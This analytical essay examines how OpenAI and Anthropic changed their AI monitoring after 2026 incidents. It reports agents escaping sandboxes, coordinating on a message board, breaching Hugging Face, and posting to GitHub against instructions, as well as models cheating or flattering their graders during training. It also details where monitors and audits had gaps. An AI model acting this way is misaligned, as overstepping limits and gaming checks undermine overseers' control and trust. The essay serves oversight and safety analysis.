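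Ocasio's theory also fits part of what happened. OpenAI says an internal team noticed the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know of it or did not understand its significance. The company says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It now plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can decide to pause the activity.

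The delay left the agents free and may also have let training reinforce their misbehaviour. The research model behind most of the breach had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and get online. OpenAI also found that its training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, such as copying a hidden answer. A model can therefore learn to repeat a failure that goes unnoticed in training, which makes early detection more valuable there than in a one-off test.

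Another warning came from a model that OpenAI had already withdrawn once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first allowed only for limited internal use. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging platform, although the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them on GitHub.

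OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low severity. It had restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July.

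thezvi praises the pause but thinks OpenAI was treating symptoms. He argues that the company did not examine why its earlier monitoring had caught the problem only after the fact, or how it would catch new behaviour that it hadn't anticipated. The first objection seems stronger. Monitoring a whole session should help with some unfamiliar behaviour, because the monitor considers what a series of actions is leading to. But OpenAI had learned that a persistent model might leave its sandbox to finish a task, and that lesson applied equally to the cyber evaluations, where the misalignment monitors stayed off.

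### What OpenAI changed after the breach

After the breach, which began in an evaluation, OpenAI extended its monitoring to training runs and other evaluations. It eventually aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to the new monitoring systems and to alignment research. He did not say how much, but his statement is unusually direct evidence of a warning changing how a developer allocates its resources.

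OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. Under the plan in its August report, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, the evaluation had continued unless somebody decided to stop it. Diario TI reports that by late October the company was also working on an automatic pause that would take effect if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

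In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. If OpenAI had extended its monitors only to cyber evaluations, they would have missed the incident, because it happened in training.

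OpenAI has also replayed the recorded activity from July through its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. Like the company's August estimate, the replay also benefits from hindsight.

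Thirty hours of warning also helps only if responders act on it. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach and led responders to agents using the message board, yet the evaluation continued. OpenAI believes its responders would now have had time to interrupt the agents. This is reasonable given the new rule on pausing, but the replay tested only the monitors. The September escape is better evidence of how responders act because they didn't know in advance how it would end.

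OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists other checks on the monitors, including simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red teaming. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has not published numerical detection rates. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, but acknowledges that the advantage came partly from tuning the monitors' instructions for Sol. That is a good reason to repeat the tests whenever OpenAI changes the monitoring model.

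### Anthropic before and after the summer

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It planned to keep looking for new ways its classifiers could be defeated and to improve its controls on users with exemptions. Anthropic assumed in both plans that the classifiers were running, but they weren't on the contractor platforms, which it did not then consider a source of risk.

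In August, after discovering the lapse, Anthropic concluded that other gaps it didn't know about had become more likely. This is sound reasoning, because a lapse is evidence about the process that allowed it. Suppose the company had thought there was a 20% chance that its records of where safeguards ran were unreliable. Suppose also that unreliable records would lead to a long lapse in 60% of years and reliable ones in 10%. With these invented numbers, the chance that the records are unreliable after one lapse is:

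$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.6$$

One discovery would raise the chance from 20% to 60%. Fixing the contractor platforms would not lower it again, because the records might be wrong elsewhere too. The sensible response to this kind of warning is to check surfaces that have not failed.

By 31 August, Anthropic had built a real-time classifier for its internal cyber evaluations, adapted it for training environments, and asked outside testers to adopt similar monitoring. It had also looked beyond the original incident by searching recent transcripts from its internal evaluations, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. The search found several faulty sandbox settings that models had made use of, though none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

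Anthropic's new practices require partners to confirm before a test begins that the sandbox is closed, that the task can be completed, and that the instructions state which systems the model may touch. The second check reflects a lesson OpenAI also learned, that agents given impossible tasks often look for another way to succeed. Anthropic was still developing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for purposes other than testing.

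Anthropic had also acted on problems before they harmed anyone outside the company. In February, staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please whatever graded it. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments that had caused this. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, checked them all, and found problems in more than 10%.

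The same month, Anthropic began a broad effort to improve security because its models and its use of agents were outgrowing its defences, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This is the clearest case of a company acting on a forecast rather than in response to a failure. But Anthropic later wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", particularly those run by outside partners. It had anticipated the danger from more capable models but had not checked every place where those models ran.

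Acting early also didn't prevent some familiar mistakes. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Reviewers who see many false alarms may reasonably start to expect more. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Does monitoring follow the last incident?

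The cases support this claim only in part. The table compares what each company changed with where the warning had occurred.

| Warning | What changed | How far the change reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: sycophantic update, April 2025 | Sycophancy tests and a broader rule for blocking releases | Related harms in the same product, after about six months |
| OpenAI: long-running model, first half of 2026 | New tests and a monitor for whole sessions | Internal use of that model; misalignment monitors stayed off in the cyber evaluations |
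| OpenAI: network scan, 27 June 2026 | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | – |
| OpenAI: server outage, 5 July 2026 | Blocks on the routes agents had used | The affected server and workloads that used it |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Misalignment monitoring and new rules for alerts | Training, evaluations and most internal agent use |
| Anthropic: cheating in training, February 2026 | Discarded training and repaired environments | All production training environments, from April |
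| Anthropic: break-ins during tests, July 2026 | Real-time classifier and wider offline monitoring | Training, most internal agents and outside testers |

Severity and publicity seem to strongly affect how much an organisation changes after a warning, as Dillon and Tinsley's work would predict. At OpenAI, the warnings of 27 June and 5 July led to no change or a narrow one, while the public breach led to a change across much of the company. But Anthropic's February rollback and April freeze followed problems that outsiders didn't know about, so publicity isn't necessary for change.

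OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and Sabin reports that Meta, too, disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing. One company's incident can therefore improve monitoring at others, but several companies may then search the same kind of surface at once and neglect other kinds.

The order of events doesn't prove that incidents caused all of these changes. Models were becoming more capable throughout 2026 and both companies were using more agents, so the companies would probably have expanded monitoring anyway. Anthropic had listed better internal coverage as an aim in April. Companies also have a reason to describe planned improvements as responses to an incident, because doing so suggests they have learned from it.

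Hindsight makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), where people read the same account of a nineteenth-century war with four possible outcomes. He told different groups that different outcomes had occurred, and each group rated its outcome as more likely than the other groups did. Anyone reading OpenAI's timeline now knows which alerts to notice, but the on-call staff on 27 June did not. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

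OpenAI describes the breach as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been hard to foresee, but by the end of June each element had appeared separately at OpenAI, in training runs or in the long-running model. These warnings were informative even if they did not predict an attack on Hugging Face.

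Whether to act on a weak warning depends on how much a pause would cost compared with a breach. If a day's pause costs $200,000 and a breach would cost $50 million (both figures are invented), pausing an evaluation is worthwhile if it prevents a breach at least once in every 250 alerts, even if the other 249 are harmless. Hindsight bias is a good reason not to blame the people on call, but it does not justify a rule that lets an evaluation continue by default.

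Learning from the last incident is often sensible, because the incident showed that the failure is possible and the conditions that produced it may still be present. Agents escaped again in September, for example. But it would be a mistake to spend the whole budget on known failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents the company's fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and pairs them with monitoring and adversarial audits.

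### Rules with nothing to flag

An absence of incidents can also change monitoring. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how safeguards on internal coding agents might weaken without any single part failing. The team, which includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, built a model of a generic AI company from public documents. They analysed it with methods that engineers developed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

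In one scenario, a company removes monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem. Meanwhile, exceptions to its permissions accumulate, the same number of reviewers must check more code, and nobody updates the agent's instructions after the model changes. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but they all respond to the same influences, such as pressure to be productive and tiredness with alerts, so they weaken several safeguards at once. A company that counts on one safeguard to catch what another misses may find that both have become less strict.

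Deleting a rule because it has flagged nothing is especially risky for rare events, since a lack of alerts doesn't show whether the rule doesn't work or has had nothing to catch. If an event happens once every five years on average, at random times, the chance of a year without one is e⁻⁰·², or 82%. A company that reviewed its rules annually and deleted every one without a true alert would therefore discard a working rule for this event about four times in five.

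Synthetic attacks can help show whether a rule that has never flagged a real attack would catch one. If it flags 18 of 20 realistic synthetic attacks, it is probably worth keeping. If it flags none, the company should repair or replace it. Keeping every rule forever would also be a mistake, because false alarms take up reviewers' time and can hide real problems.

Carlucci and colleagues did not observe this pattern inside a company. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they acknowledge that they modelled how work is supposed to happen, which may differ from practice. Vaughan's and Haunschild's findings make the pattern plausible, but nobody outside the developers knows how often it occurs. Finding out would take a year or two of records on deleted rules and open exceptions.

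The same analysis also found that the published documents identify someone who can expand a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can restrict it at that stage. Companies may well have such a person without saying so. If they don't, several people have to find a weak warning convincing before the company restricts use, while one person can expand it.

### Looking without a warning

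Some remedies, such as Sheahan's method of finding mistakes from users' reactions, don't require a previous failure. But that method is little help in a test environment or a training run, where there are no users.

OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged traffic can work without users. The most advanced training runs and internal coding skip the first classifiers and go straight to a more capable reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The sample therefore matters most for the remaining workloads, where the first classifiers might repeatedly overlook the same unfamiliar behaviour.

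A random sample also lets a developer estimate what its classifiers miss. If the classifiers pass a million transcripts, a 5% sample contains 50,000. Finding four serious problems in the sample would suggest about 80 in the million. If reviewers found none, there could still be up to about 60 by the 3/*n* rule. Records of past alerts can't supply either figure. Both estimates depend on the reviewer's accuracy, and a model used as the reviewer may misjudge the same transcripts as the classifiers.

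Random review can't catch problems in traffic that never reaches the review system, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms. An inventory of the places where models are used, and the safeguards on each, could have revealed that gap. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November 2026 as a way to track and stop AI workloads, which suggests that OpenAI also sees a need for such an inventory.

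An inventory compiled by asking each team what it runs would probably leave out whatever everyone had forgotten. Starting from records that exist for other reasons, such as computing bills or the logs of the servers that run the models, is safer. If a company's servers produced 100 billion words in a week and its monitors received 92 billion, the company would know that 8 billion had not reached the monitors, without needing a theory about what might be wrong with them. This comparison wouldn't cover models running on somebody else's computers, or show whether the monitors can recognise harm.

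Rotating audits send reviewers to places that have given no cause for concern. Suppose a developer has 20 surfaces and audits four each quarter in a fixed order, covering all of them in 15 months. An eleven-month lapse on one surface, like the one on the contractor platforms, would span three or four audits, which would have a 60% to 80% chance of including that surface. Choosing surfaces at random each quarter would lower the chance to between 49% and 59%, but would make it harder for a team to tidy up just before its audit. A developer could combine the two approaches by auditing every surface in each cycle without announcing the order.

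An organisation could estimate how many gaps remain undiscovered by having two teams search independently. If one team finds ten gaps and the other finds eight, including four that the first team also found, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six probably remain. The true number may be higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious gaps, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

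Outside audits of this kind are still rare. METR's company-wide exercise was a pilot, and the follow-up to the later test of OpenAI's monitoring was hard to get right. METR first reported that OpenAI had fixed every vulnerability METR found, then corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still in progress. Carlucci and colleagues suggest regularly giving auditors figures on coverage, the time between an alert and a response, and the number and age of exceptions. The public would get only totals or redacted versions, since the details could help an attacker.

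A developer could also require a written monitoring case for each workload. Before starting a training run, an evaluation or a contractor project, a team would have to explain which failures could occur, which monitors would detect them, and who could stop the work. It would also have to provide evidence that the monitors were receiving data. A team that wanted to run without monitoring would then have to justify it, whereas usually somebody else has to notice that the monitoring is missing.

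Other industries have tried something similar. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to produce a safety case, a structured argument that an installation is acceptably safe. The results depend on how seriously people take the work. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. A developer that approved every monitoring case within an hour could miss real dangers in the same way.

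The summer's three main gaps offer a rough way to compare these remedies. The estimates below were made with hindsight, so they are probably a little generous.

| Remedy | Anthropic's contractor platforms | OpenAI's cyber evaluations | Anthropic's partner evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of unflagged traffic | No, because the records were missing | Probably, if it had included these evaluations | Unlikely at a low sampling rate |
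| Inventory of surfaces | Yes, if it checked that records were arriving | Yes | Yes, though finding the break-ins would take a fuller review |
| Rotating audits | Perhaps, depending on the schedule | Perhaps | Perhaps, with the partner's cooperation |
| Monitoring case | Yes, if the team had to show that data was arriving | Yes, unless OpenAI had approved an exception | Yes, if it covered partners' environments |

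A monitoring case would most likely fail through exceptions, because some workloads have a good reason to run without a particular safeguard. Anthropic is building technical controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. Deliberate exceptions could expire after a set period, turning the safeguard back on unless someone justifies the exception again. With a 90-day limit, the setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have come up for review at least three times before April.
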